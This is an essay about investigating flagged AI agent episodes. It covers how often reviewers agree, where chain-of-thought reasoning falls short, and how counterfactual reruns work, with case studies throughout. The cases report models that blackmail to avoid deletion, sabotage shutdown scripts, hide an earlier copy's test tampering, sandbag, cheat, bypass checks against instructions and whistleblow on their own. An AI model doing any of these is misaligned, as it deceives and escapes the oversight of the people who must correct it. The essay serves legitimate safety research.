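Rule-breaking is hard to label. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), two people labelled 120 customer-service episodes on three questions and agreed least on whether the agent had complied with company policy. Specialists can agree much more closely on clearer material. Two deception researchers labelled 600 scenarios for *DECOR* (2026) and reached a kappa of 0.87 on the model's reasoning and 0.84 on its responses, but only 0.55 on responses about education. They worked from definitions of three kinds of deception: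 inventing facts, leaving out material risks, and using vague language to hide problems.

No study appears to have measured how often professional incident reviewers agree with one another, or how often they are right. The closest evidence comes from online workers, graduate students, and researchers labelling their own experiments.

Time also limits human review. The workers in Smith and colleagues' study needed 10 to 40 minutes per transcript. At 25 minutes each, one reviewer would need about ten working weeks to review a thousand alerts, and a second independent reading would double that. The study's conversations had at most 12 turns, and some agent transcripts are far longer.

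### People and AI judges

Using another AI model to do the labelling can save time, and AI judges match people well on questions about what an agent did. In *hacktrace* (2026), a person read 305 records of coding agents without seeing the automatic labels. The person's judgments matched 97% of the labels on whether the agent had taken a shortcut to pass its tests, and 78.5% on the kind of shortcut. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), doctoral students with expertise in safety checked an AI judge's decisions on reward hacking and disagreed with it on at most two of 40 cases for each model tested.

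Concealment is harder to judge. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) tested whether AI judges and a person agreed on how open a model's reasoning had been about confirmed reward hacks. One judge, GPT-5.5, agreed with the person on 87% of 150 cases. But it classified 35% of the full set of 491 cases as deceptive, while the person classified 24% of the 150-case sample that way. A company relying on the AI judge would have counted roughly 50% more cases as deceptive.

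AI judges can also share an error. *BAITBENCH* (2026) used two AI judges to look for reward hacking in machine-learning tasks, and they agreed on 93.6% of runs. In a smaller human check of 25 cases, which concentrated on disputed ones, each judge matched the person on only 19. The person disagreed with both judges in five of the 23 cases where the judges agreed with each other.

The table compares kappas from several studies, four of which are described here. *Hippo* (2026) applied a simple label to 200 records of agents browsing the web. *Lies We Can See* (2026) asked people and an AI judge to mark deceptive behaviour step by step in 48 logs of simulated social encounters. *LH-Deception* (2025) compared an AI auditor with three experts on ten long interactions. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) compared how one person and one model labelled the purpose of 56 steps, such as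 planning or retrieving information.

| What the reader had to decide | Study | Kappa, two people | Kappa, person and AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A simple label on a web-browsing run | *Hippo* | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Whether a coding agent took a shortcut | *hacktrace* | – | 0.94 |
| Whether the model's reasoning was deceptive | *DECOR* | 0.87 | – |
| Which deceptive behaviours occurred at each step | *Lies We Can See* | 0.79 | 0.71 |
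| Whether a round of a long interaction involved deception | *LH-Deception* | – | 0.73 |
| Whether the reasoning admitted or hid a reward hack | *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* | – | 0.70 |
| Whether an agent pressed its case, threatened, refused or changed its offer | Smith and colleagues | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| What a single step was for | *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* | – | 0.11 to 0.43 |

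The readers and the frequency of each label vary between rows, so small gaps between rows mean little. People and AI judges generally agree on visible acts but disagree about what an act was for. This is a difficulty for model forensics, where the verdict usually depends on the act's purpose.

Two sets of scores can correlate strongly and still lead to different verdicts. In *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), 50 people and an AI judge scored models' behaviour in 50 difficult scenarios, and their scores had a correlation of 0.84. When the researchers converted the scores into pass, borderline or fail, agreement was only 70%. More than half of the scenarios were designed to be borderline, but reviewers of flagged episodes probably see many borderline cases too.

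In Smith and colleagues' study, people agreed with the AI scorer more often than with each other. One explanation is that individual readers were careless or confused and the scorer was more consistent. When both readers gave the same answer to a yes-or-no question, they agreed with the scorer 84% of the time. However, when the researchers audited the scorer's work on 104 transcripts, they found that 23% of the statements it had marked as false claims were not false claims.

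### Detecting sabotage without the reasoning

One study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), did have known correct answers. It used transcripts from SHADE-Arena, a set of tests in which an agent has an ordinary task and a secret harmful one. The researchers removed the agents' reasoning and asked members of the public whether the behaviour was suspicious. On 64 test transcripts, the majority answer was right 42% of the time, compared with 58% for GPT-5-mini. Two thirds of the transcripts in the full set showed successful sabotage, so a reader who called everything suspicious would have scored higher than both.

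A flaw in the answer key may have lowered these scores. Xu and colleagues treated a transcript as innocent if the agent had not completed its secret task, so a reader who noticed a failed attempt would be marked wrong. Readers also spent an average of only about three minutes per item across the whole study.

People and the model made different errors. People noticed things that resembled everyday fraud, such as manipulation on social media, whereas the model was better at finding wrong amounts buried in routine transactions. In the case of the deleted monitor, this suggests having an AI model compare each change with the instructions while a person considers whether the agent's explanation makes sense.

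### When the reviewer sees the AI's opinion first

A reviewer who opens an alert already knows that the monitor found something wrong. Xu and colleagues tested a related situation by giving people questions on which an AI model had low confidence, mostly about general knowledge and reasoning. Before answering, people saw the model's two most likely answers, with explanations. These suggestions raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model had answered correctly. The 5.3-point gain on questions it had answered incorrectly was not statistically significant.

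Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, which is a little strong because the suggestions did not make people measurably worse on the questions the model got wrong. They did find that people fixed on the first suggestion and discounted the second, even when the second was correct. A monitor's summary usually offers one interpretation, which may be worse than offering two, but this experiment didn't test that.

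Visible labels can also make checking superficial. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), one author reviewed 90 agent transcripts with the automatic labels visible, and confirmed all the labels in a single step for 67 of them. The paper warns that this procedure favours agreement. A company that wants an independent check on its monitor should have at least some reviewers read the transcript before they see the alert's category and severity.

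### What the chain of thought leaves out

A model's chain of thought can also be wrong about how the model reached its answer. Researchers usually test this by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B. If the model switches to B and never mentions the hint, its chain of thought has omitted what drove the answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which models trained to reason mentioned the hint they had used less than 20% of the time, though still more often than models without that training.

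Hints are a hard test because a model can copy an answer without reasoning. Du and colleagues showed this with 100 stories about personal conflicts. Without a hint, 58% of a small model's responses contained at least one step that changed the likely verdict. With a hint, only 15% did, and the model followed the hint 95% of the time. Its reasoning, including any sentence that mentioned the hint, mostly no longer affected the verdict. Du and colleagues also cite work suggesting that reasoning is more faithful when the model needs it to do the task. An agent can delete a module without much thought, so its motive may never appear in its reasoning, but an elaborate cover-up takes planning and is more likely to leave a record.

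Misleading reasoning occurs even without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found rare cases on ordinary factual and mathematical questions. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) changed details of prompts to see what a model's choices depended on. In one example, the model attributed its choice of the cartoon *Phineas and Ferb* to the show's fame, which was not the real cause. In others, the reasoning contained nothing false but omitted an important part of the decision. A reviewer would find an omission harder to notice because there is no claim to check.

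These rates don't carry over reliably from one model to another. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews evidence that faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. It also describes work in which the reasoning seemed more faithful than the answer the user sees.

A chain of thought is therefore much more useful for raising suspicion than for removing it. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that the key was to intervene subtly, a reviewer had good reason to take the statement seriously. A reviewer can infer much less from the absence of such a statement, because misaligned agents may mention their motives as rarely as models mention the hints they use.

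Even so, reading the model's reasoning is the fastest way for a reviewer to find possible explanations. Xu and colleagues removed the reasoning from their transcripts because it made the deception too easy for both people and AI models to find. It was easy partly because the agents had been explicitly told to deceive, and a model acting on its own might write less about it. In the tests for *Would this change your answer?*, adding tools that examine a model's internals did not improve on explanations based on the transcript alone. The reasoning also tends to mention something an investigator can change, such as the delay that a monitoring module adds to every step.

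## Rerunning the episode with one thing changed

Suppose the agent that deleted its monitoring module wrote that the module delayed every step. An investigator can speed the module up, rerun the episode repeatedly from the same point and count how often the agent still deletes it. In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues found that counterfactual reruns like this were by far their most effective way to check an explanation of a model's behaviour. They also found these reruns surprisingly hard to do well, because an edit often changes more or less than the investigator intended.

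### Reading first, then editing

The method has three steps. Investigators first read many runs of the same episode by hand, including the chain of thought, and list the explanations that come up. Then they change the prompt or the environment in a way that should give different results depending on which explanation is right. Finally, they check the result with independent methods, such as questioning the model. *Model Incrimination* describes a two-step protocol that combines the second and third of these.

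*If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes two ways to use a change to the prompt or environment. One is to remove a suspected cause and see how much the behaviour depends on it, as with the faster module. The other is to test a prediction about what else the model would do if it had a particular motive. If the agent wanted speed, for instance, deletions should become steadily more common as the module's delay grows from a millisecond to a minute. Investigations often start by removing suspected causes to find out which ones matter, then move on to testing predictions, which provides most of the evidence for a particular motive.

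A change can greatly affect a model's behavior without revealing its motive. The post reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash often cheated on puzzles and that changes to the prompt rarely stopped it. When the researchers had it play against a human, the vast majority of the cheating disappeared. The model may avoid cheating when another person would lose by it, or a human opponent may make the rules seem more serious. An investigator could try to distinguish these explanations by replacing the human with a computer opponent and keeping the rules just as strict.

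Predictions are more convincing when investigators write them down in advance, because afterwards they can think of a motive to fit almost any result. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), a paper on cheating by AI models, set out its hypotheses in a protocol before data collection began for its first study. It asked whether agents cheat less after reading a note that a human checks every change. Investigators could usefully test the same question in the case of the deleted monitor.

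### How many runs a comparison needs

An investigator who edits an episode and reruns it is comparing two rates, and both are estimates. If a behaviour occurs in a share p of n runs, the standard error of that rate is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

A range of two standard errors either side of the measured rate will contain the true rate about 95% of the time. For the difference between two rates, the standard error is

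√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

Suppose a behaviour appears in 65% of runs before an edit and 35% after it, with 100 runs of each version. The standard error of the difference is 6.7 percentage points. The 30-point drop is more than four times that, so it is almost certainly real. A drop from 65% to 59% would be smaller than one standard error and could easily be chance.

Rare behaviour takes many more runs to measure. Suppose the agent deletes its monitor in 4 of 100 runs before an edit and in none of 100 afterwards. The formula gives the second rate a standard error of zero, which can't be right, so it is better to ask how high the true rate could be. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no deletions in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 5% when p is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. No deletions in 100 runs is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to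 about 3%, not far below the original 4%. If the edit had no effect, all four deletions would still fall in the 100 unedited runs about 6% of the time.

To detect a drop from 4% to 1%, the investigator would need about 215 runs of each version for the expected difference to equal two standard errors. Even then, the measured difference would be smaller than that about half the time.

Trying many edits creates false leads. If an investigator tests 20 edits that do nothing and counts any difference of two standard errors as real, there is roughly a 64% chance that at least one will seem to have an effect. The investigator can check a promising edit by repeating it with fresh runs.

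Models also react to changes that carry no meaning. *In other words*, a study of how phrasing affects alignment tests, cites earlier findings that adding or omitting punctuation can affect a model's output. An investigator who deletes a suspicious sentence should therefore also try deleting an irrelevant sentence of about the same length. If both deletions have the same effect, the content of the suspicious sentence probably wasn't the cause.

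*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of the randomness by keeping the model's response fixed. The method is to change the prompt and measure how the probability of each word in that response changes. This can show where in the response the edit matters, but an investigator still needs ordinary reruns to learn how often the agent would act differently.

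### Why Kimi K2.5 warned the investors

In their most detailed example, Singh and colleagues asked Kimi K2.5, a model from Moonshot AI, to improve an email seeking investment for a company based in Myanmar. The company's files included a legal review showing that a government security agency provided 73% of the company's revenue and used its product to track an ethnic minority. The email would go out automatically that afternoon. In 65% of runs, the model disclosed the problem in the email, which the researchers count as whistleblowing. They used another AI model to classify the runs.

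The investigators first checked whether the surveillance had triggered the whistleblowing. When they replaced that part of the review with routine content, the whistleblowing stopped completely. They then read the model's reasoning and found several possible motives: ethical objections to the surveillance, a belief that the law required disclosure, and a wish to protect the investors or the company. The reasoning also often mentioned that the model was working in an automated process whose logs people rarely checked. This might lead a model that already objects to surveillance to act without waiting for a human, though it isn't a reason to object in the first place.

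The table shows what happened when they changed these factors.

| Change to the scenario | Rate of whistleblowing |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| The product tracks vehicles instead of people | 35% |
| The prompt no longer mentions the automated process and its rarely checked logs | 51% |
| The review states that investors face no financial risk | 54% |
| The review states that the company's operations are lawful | 56% |
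| The company is in Sweden instead of Myanmar | 59% |
| The model learns that disclosure would seriously damage the company | 64% |
| Several major factors removed together | About 3% |

Removing the ethical content had more than twice the effect of any other single change, so it was probably the main cause. The smaller effects are less certain. With 100 runs of each version, for example, drops of 9 or 11 points would be less than two standard errors. But the combined result shows that the ethical content was not the only cause, since more than half of the original whistleblowing remained without it.

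The warning about damage to the company made almost no difference. This is informative because the model often discussed the warning in its reasoning, so it had evidently noticed the warning and disclosed the problem anyway. The disclosure rate was still 57% when the warning was that disclosure would probably put the company out of business.

Singh and colleagues then tested a prediction. A model with a simple ethical objection to the surveillance should disclose it whoever receives the email. But the rate varied enormously with the recipient:

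- The company's board: 88%
- New investors: 65%
- A company considering buying it: 56%
- A reporter: 29%
- A licensing regulator: 23%
- Readers of an internal newsletter: 16%
- Landlords: 11%

They conclude that the model was mainly trying to protect people who were about to make a financial decision without the facts. The low rates for reporters and regulators support this, since a model that wanted to hold the company to account would be expected to tell them. The result for the board is harder to interpret, because a board has both a financial stake and the power to end the contract. The rate for landlords may also be low because an email to a landlord seems an odd place to raise human rights. Still, the experiment rules out the simplest ethical explanation, which an investigator might have accepted after seeing only the vehicle edit.

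Both findings can be true. The surveillance gave the model something to disclose, and the recipient affected whether the model thought disclosure was warranted. A single motive would not account for both findings.

### Causes that hide behind other causes

Moving the company to Sweden lowered whistleblowing by only six points, so someone testing one factor at a time would probably have dismissed the country as a cause. The country looked more important when Singh and colleagues combined edits. In a version that already lacked several of the stronger causes, moving the company to Sweden lowered the rate from 18% to 13%.

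They then removed a sentence saying that the company's investor materials described the client vaguely as "regional security services". This sentence gave the model a separate reason to speak up, because it suggested that the company was misleading investors. The rate stayed at 19% when they removed only this sentence, and fell to 3% when they also moved the company to Sweden.

Neither change did much by itself because the other reason was still there. The same could be true of the deleted monitor. If the agent would delete the module either because it is slow or because it reports to the security team, then fixing only the speed or removing only the reporting will barely affect the deletion rate. An investigator who tried each edit alone would wrongly dismiss both explanations.

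The number of runs needed to test every combination grows quickly. Ten factors that can each be present or absent make 1,024 versions of the scenario, and at 100 runs each that is more than 100,000 runs. Singh and colleagues started with the strongest causes and tested the others after removing those, which takes far fewer runs but can miss combinations.

The effect of a factor can also depend on the scenario. When Singh and colleagues told Kimi K2.5 that the Myanmar surveillance was lawful, whistleblowing fell by nine points. In another scenario, the company helped a government relocate people to make way for infrastructure. A general statement that this was lawful cut whistleblowing from 62% to 33%, while citing specific laws cut it only to 46%. The researchers could not explain why the vaguer statement had the larger effect. A finding about what drives a model in one episode may therefore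 not apply to another, even a similar one.

### A note from an earlier copy

In the second case, DeepSeek R1 took a simple mathematics test and then had to say whether it had noticed anything suspicious. In a file of notes, a previous instance of the model explained that it had replaced the original questions with easy ones so that nobody could accurately assess the model for use in autonomous weapons. The previous instance had answered "NO" to the same question to keep the tampering secret. R1 also answered "NO" in 46.9% of runs.

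Singh and colleagues had to check whether R1's answer was deception or an honest mistake, since R1 might have thought the question didn't cover the notes. They ran a version in which the earlier copy had tampered with the test for fun, so that R1 had little reason to protect it. R1 hid the tampering in only 1 of 86 runs, so it evidently understood that the question covered the notes.

After reading R1's reasoning, they suspected it wanted to act consistently with its earlier copy. They tested this by attributing the tampering to a developer at the company who objected to the weapons work. The deception rate fell to 7.4%, about a sixth of what it had been. In the other models they tried, the rate fell by at most half, so a general flaw in the scenario is a less likely explanation.

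R1 might instead have trusted a note from an earlier copy of itself more than one from the developer. If so, it should have expressed more doubt about the developer's note. It questioned the note's truth in 16.6% of runs when the note came from the developer and 12.2% when it came from the earlier copy, a gap too small to explain the sixfold drop. This check could have supported the trust explanation, but it relies on R1's written reasoning, which may leave out doubts.

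The note ended with "I hope you understand why I did this." Deception fell substantially when the researchers deleted that line or replaced it with one telling R1 to make its own decision. Some of what had looked like loyalty to an earlier copy was therefore a response to an appeal for sympathy. In the developer version, deception hardly changed with the replacement line, so the appeal seems to have worked mainly when it came from another copy of the model.

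Singh and colleagues conclude that self-consistency, more than ethical concern, was the main cause of R1's deception. The evidence that the note's source mattered is strong, but R1 usually deceived only when the note came from an earlier copy that had also tampered for a good cause. It almost never deceived when the earlier copy had tampered for fun, and it rarely did when the note was from a developer and about weapons.

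When they varied the source and the reason together, DeepSeek v3.2 showed a different pattern. It deceived more often for the developer than for the earlier copy overall, but which source it deceived for more often depended on the reason. The researchers said they had little confidence that they could predict its behaviour with a new combination. They suggest prediction as a general measure of understanding, since an investigator who knows why a model acts should be able to forecast its behaviour in untested versions of the scenario. Few explanations of flagged episodes have been tested this way.

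### Edits that do too little or too much

An edit meant to test an explanation can fail to change what the model believes. DeepSeek R1 deliberately underperformed on an arithmetic test in 60.5% of runs, mostly because it was confused about what the user wanted. Singh and colleagues tried to end the confusion by adding a sentence saying that they wanted an accurate picture of R1's maximum ability, but it still underperformed in 50 of 143 runs, or 34.9%.

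R1's reasoning showed that it had read the new sentence but discounted it, giving more weight to the documentation, which still said that high scorers would not be deployed. A more thorough rewrite of the instructions reduced the rate to 6.3%. For comparison, when low scores carried the penalty instead, R1 scored low in about 1% of runs. Someone who stopped after the first change might have concluded that confusion explained part of the behaviour and self-preservation explained the rest. More runs would not have corrected that mistake, because the standard error was already only four points.

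Thorough edits carry the opposite risk, because they change several things at once. In another experiment, Kimi K2 Thinking had 15 guesses to find a number between 1 and 1,024. After each wrong guess, the game told it to go higher or lower, but 30% of these answers were false. Fifteen such answers provide roughly two of the ten bits of information needed to identify the number, so honest play would usually fail. The model could also cheat, because the game's code revealed which file contained the number. It cheated in 76.8% of runs. When the researchers made all the answers truthful, so that honest play would always succeed, the cheating rate dropped to 8.1%.

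To check whether the model cheated because it was taking a serious test, they then described the task as a casual guessing game, and cheating fell 20 points to 56.5%. But the casual description also made the model more likely to treat the task as a hacking puzzle with a hidden trick, which probably encouraged cheating. Singh and colleagues argue that the drop therefore understates the effect of the test framing. They are probably right, but they did not measure how much cheating the puzzle interpretation added, so the true size of the effect is unknown.

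The same problem could affect a case in *If we had a misalignment warning shot*. Kimi K2 Thinking was supposed to make another model better at solving mathematics problems, but it often copied the answers to the practice problems into that model's instructions. It stopped when the software made it write down after every turn whether it risked doing this. The post treats this as evidence that the copying came from poor judgement rather than reward hacking. But besides prompting the model to think, writing the note may have suggested that someone was checking, and a model that knew it was cheating might have stopped for that reason. Having the model write a similar note about something unrelated, such as its formatting, would help to separate the two explanations.

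These errors are easier to catch by reading the reasoning before and after an edit than by looking at the rates alone. In the funding email case, the model no longer cited human rights as a reason once the product tracked vehicles, which suggests that the edit worked as intended. Singh and colleagues would like software to do more of this checking, for example by measuring which words in the reasoning become more or less likely after an edit.

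### One sentence in a blackmail test

Sometimes a single sentence in the prompt causes most of an alarming result. In 2025, Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* reported that models from several developers would blackmail a person in a simulated company to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 did so in 96% of runs in one comparison. According to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, Hopman and colleagues later studied blackmail by models threatened with deletion. Their prompt told the model to analyse its situation and consider what it meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Removing that instruction reduced blackmail by Claude Opus 4.1 from 86% to 18%.

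The post includes this among its benign explanations, and it weakens the claim that the model would resort to blackmail unprompted, though an 18% blackmail rate is still high. The result also doesn't show what motivated the model when the sentence was present. The sentence may have suggested that the user wanted drastic action, which would make the blackmail a kind of obedience. Or it may have led the model to notice a threat and act to avoid it, in which case the sentence only brought out a motive of self-preservation. An investigator could test this by keeping the sentence but telling the model that the user would not want it to resist deletion.

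*From 8B to frontier* tested 22 models from nine developers in scenarios involving blackmail, espionage and murder, with instructions that ranged from safety-minded to permissive. It found substantially less of this behaviour in the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. A commenter on the post says the latest Claude and GPT models are extremely good at telling a test from real use, and some of the improvement may depend on that.

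### When the model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness complicates the blackmail result in a less obvious way. In *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini models coding tasks in Google's own alignment research code, with opportunities to misbehave. The models did not scheme unprompted, but they sometimes did when the prompt encouraged them to think about their situation or pursue goals, or gave them a hidden goal. They rarely showed signs of recognising a test, and when they did, this kind of prompting was usually the cause, rather than the task itself. Deleting a sentence of this kind from a prompt could therefore make a model both less inclined to scheme and less suspicious that it is being tested.

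The direction of the second effect depends on how the model responds to suspicion. The software developer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed far more often when it wrote that the scenario was real. If Opus 4.1 was similar, and the deleted sentence had made it suspicious, removing that suspicion would have raised the rate of blackmail. The sentence's direct effect would therefore be larger than the 68-point drop.

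Other models may respond in the opposite way. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes work by Lindner and colleagues on Gemini models that recognised which bad action a test was designed to detect and deliberately took it. In separate research, Gemini 3.1 Pro often treated a scenario as a puzzle to solve by unconventional means, or as a simulation in which it should play along. When models like these suspect a test, they can behave worse than they would in real use.

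Singh and colleagues distinguish simulation awareness, where a model notices that a situation seems artificial, from cases where a model works out what the test is measuring and changes its behaviour to influence the result. Researchers often conflate the two. The second is much more damaging to an investigation, because a model that doesn't know what the researchers are looking for has no clear way to fool them.

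In the funding email case, the researchers checked whether suspecting a test changed the model's behavior by comparing runs in which it mentioned a possible test with runs in which it didn't. The whistleblowing rates were nearly identical, and they excluded the runs that mentioned a test from their analysis anyway. This is somewhat reassuring, but fewer than 10% of runs mentioned a test. Out of 100 runs, that would be fewer than ten, and even with ten, a measured rate of 65% would have a standard error of 15 points. The comparison also misses runs in which the model suspected a test without saying so in writing.

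Anthropic's comparison of runs that Claude Opus 4 classified as real or artificial has a different weakness. Because the groups depended on the model's own classification, they may have differed in other ways too. A stronger design would vary how realistic the scenario is and count both the behaviour and the mentions of testing in each version. If an edit changes how often the model mentions testing as well as how often the behaviour occurs, the investigator can't attribute the whole effect to the suspected motive.

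### Laziness, and a search for a cover-up

The third case, summarised in *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, shows how much predictions can help an investigation and where they stop helping. The researchers asked Kimi K2 Thinking to add an automatic check to a software library. The check looks for type errors, such as text where the program expects a number, before anyone can commit a change (save it to the project's history). The model then had to commit a small file of its own, but the library already contained many type errors, so the new check blocked the commit.

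The honest solution was to fix the errors. In 13% of runs, the model instead bypassed the check, against its instructions. Its reasoning often included remarks that fixing the errors would be a lot of work, along with claims that its own approach was better than the user's.

The researchers first asked whether the model was avoiding work or had misunderstood the task. If it was avoiding work, it should use workarounds less often when there were fewer errors to fix. When they reduced the number of errors, the rate of workarounds fell smoothly. If it had misunderstood, it should sometimes say that the errors didn't need fixing when asked about the situation as an outsider, but it never did.

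The smooth decline fits laziness, but it would also fit a model that gave up because it could not manage so many corrections. The remarks about effort make laziness more likely, and *Model Incrimination* concludes that the model is really disposed towards options that take less effort. An experiment could keep the number of errors the same but make them trivial to fix. A model that mainly lacked the ability should then succeed, while one that disliked long, repetitive work should still take shortcuts.

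Whether the laziness was misalignment depends on whether the model knew that its user would object. The researchers predicted that a model that knew this would try to hide what it had done. To test this, they let the model choose how much of its work a reviewer would examine, and only a broad review would find the workaround. They expected a model that was hiding a workaround to choose the narrow review more often than one that had fixed all the errors, but they never saw this.

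This could have several explanations besides innocence. The model may have suspected a test, or not understood that a narrow review would protect it. It may also have known that the user would object but been unwilling to hide the workaround, in which case the workaround would still count as misalignment.

The number of useful runs is another limit. At a workaround rate of 13%, 100 runs provide only about 13 in which a cover-up could occur. If none of the 13 contains one, the true rate of cover-ups among workarounds could still be as high as about 20%. Lowering that upper bound to 3% would take about 100 workarounds, or nearly 800 runs. Even that many runs would not help if the model had misunderstood the choice of review.

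A positive control would show whether the test can detect concealment. The researchers could tell a copy of the model to take the shortcut and keep it secret, then see whether it picks the narrow review. If it did, the original model's failure to pick that review in ordinary runs would be stronger evidence that it wasn't concealing the shortcut. They could also state in the prompt that workarounds are unacceptable. A model that had misjudged its user should then stop, unless it explains the new sentence away as R1 did. If it carried on, it would be much harder to argue that it didn't know the workaround was unacceptable.

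The researchers concluded that the laziness was real and that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment, but added that they could easily be wrong.

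## Two disputes over what the reruns showed

Investigators have twice concluded from reruns that a model was confused about its instructions, and both times other researchers replied that this conclusion explained away a real motive. In one case, models disabled a shutdown script, and in the other, a model deliberately failed an arithmetic test. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both investigations.

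### The shutdown script

In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety group, gave models a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, a message warned that the computer would shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of the first 100 runs and carried on with the problems. Some models still did this when the prompt told them to allow the shutdown.

For Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested Gemini 2.5 Pro in a similar setting they had built. The model had to call a command to receive each problem and submit all its answers at the end. On the third call, it received a message that the next call would shut it down. Making that call would prevent it from submitting its answers, so it could not follow both of its instructions. The researchers ran each version 1,000 times and counted a run as compliant only if the model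 called the command in its next turn.

| What Gemini 2.5 Pro was told | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over every other instruction, and it should keep calling the command | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100% |
| Nothing in advance, but the shutdown request comes only after it has submitted its answers | 100% |

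In the runs that failed despite the warning, the model sometimes only listed files or read the script. In others it tried to rename a file or remove the script's permission to run. In its reasoning, the model always mentioned the need to finish the task or at least save its progress. The clearer instructions also worked on o3 and o4-mini, neither of which tried to avoid shutdown in 500 runs.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that the models resisted because it was unclear which instruction took priority. They called this a risk of accidents rather than evidence of misalignment. They did not claim that their wording would work elsewhere, and they did not rule out a mild preference for staying on.

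The edit that brought compliance to 100% set the priority and also told the model to keep calling the command, because Gemini had sometimes tried to accept a shutdown by ceasing to act. The strict definition counts those attempts as non-compliant. The result therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from setting the priority and how much from explaining what compliance meant.

A commenter objected that the 84% version was hardly ambiguous, and asked whether you would hide your pen if you had been told to take a maths quiz and to let anyone who tried to take the pen have it. One of the investigators answered that an escape room was a better comparison, because a player who hears that picking up a key will end the game early may assume that the real puzzle is to get the key without ending the game. Gemini's reasoning often included a similar idea. In 33% of the non-compliant runs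 without a warning and 89% of those with one, it raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge.

Those percentages would be more convincing alongside the same figure for compliant runs. If Gemini suspected a puzzle just as often when it complied, the suspicion would not explain why it resisted. The escape-room reading also matters for the verdict, because a model that believes its user wants it to get round the shutdown has made a mistake, though a dangerous one if the shutdown is real.

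### Why Palisade still found resistance

Palisade later tested thirteen models in more than 100,000 trials. Its paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026), reports that some models interfered with the shutdown up to 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction not to. Models were less likely to obey that instruction when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message.

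In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) reports that the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, initially resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction in the user's message to comply cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Adding that shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the task lowered Grok 4's rate to 67%. It fell to 2% only when the prompt gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

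Palisade counted resistance only when a model succeeded in answering further questions, while Google DeepMind counted any action other than immediate compliance. This difference helps explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 16% of the time after a warning in Google's test, although it had complied every time in Palisade's early tests with a similar instruction. But it can't explain why Palisade still found resistance under its clearest instructions, since Google's broader definition should lead it to count more resistance than Palisade.

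Wording explains part of that remaining gap. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's clarified prompts in their own setting, those prompts worked less well than their own. The choice of models probably explains more of it, because Google did not test Grok 4. But in Palisade's earlier tests, OpenAI's codex-mini also prevented shutdown in 47% of runs after being told to allow it even if the task was unfinished.

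Thorstad argues that most of Palisade's results for the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. That is fair for models that received a clear instruction, but the results are less reassuring for a company whose operators write ordinary, imperfect prompts. Two of the three most capable models obeyed only when the prompt mentioned shutdown.

### Does obedience show that there was no motive?

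The most substantial objection to the Google investigation came from a commenter who thought it had tested the wrong thing. Staying switched on helps with almost any goal, so researchers call it an instrumentally convergent goal. A model that has to solve maths problems can work out that it won't solve them if it is off. If it then obeys an emphatic order to shut down, the order may have outweighed that reasoning. The commenter worried that developers would have to add an order against every harmful shortcut that a capable model might find useful.

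Nanda replied by separating two versions of the idea. In the narrow version, a model resists because shutdown would keep it from finishing the task it has just been given. In the general version, training has left the model inclined to preserve itself whatever its task. He thought the narrow version, together with instruction-following, explained all the results. The general version might also be true, but he no longer considered this setting to be evidence for it.

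The commenter doubted that the distinction mattered much. They argued that a model with no lasting wish to survive could rediscover the value of staying on with each new task, and that the danger would be about the same. Nanda disagreed, because a developer who can set a model's goals in each session can also give it limits that override those goals. He would be much more worried about a goal that the model carried from one session to the next.

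They disagree mainly about future risk, but the exchange also exposes a problem for anyone investigating a past episode. Every result in the table fits both a model that was unsure of its instructions and one that had a modest reason to resist but gave way to a clear order. Likewise, if the agent that deleted its monitor stopped doing so once the prompt said that preserving the monitor came before everything else, the investigator would have found a useful fix but still wouldn't know why the agent had deleted it.

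A better test keeps the instructions the same and varies what the model stands to lose. Rajamanoharan and Nanda did this when they told Gemini that it would be wiped and replaced. But they added the threat to instructions that already produced 100% compliance, so a weak preference for survival could easily have had no visible effect. Thorstad also reads the message about a replacement as giving a reason for the shutdown, which might have made Gemini more willing to accept it.

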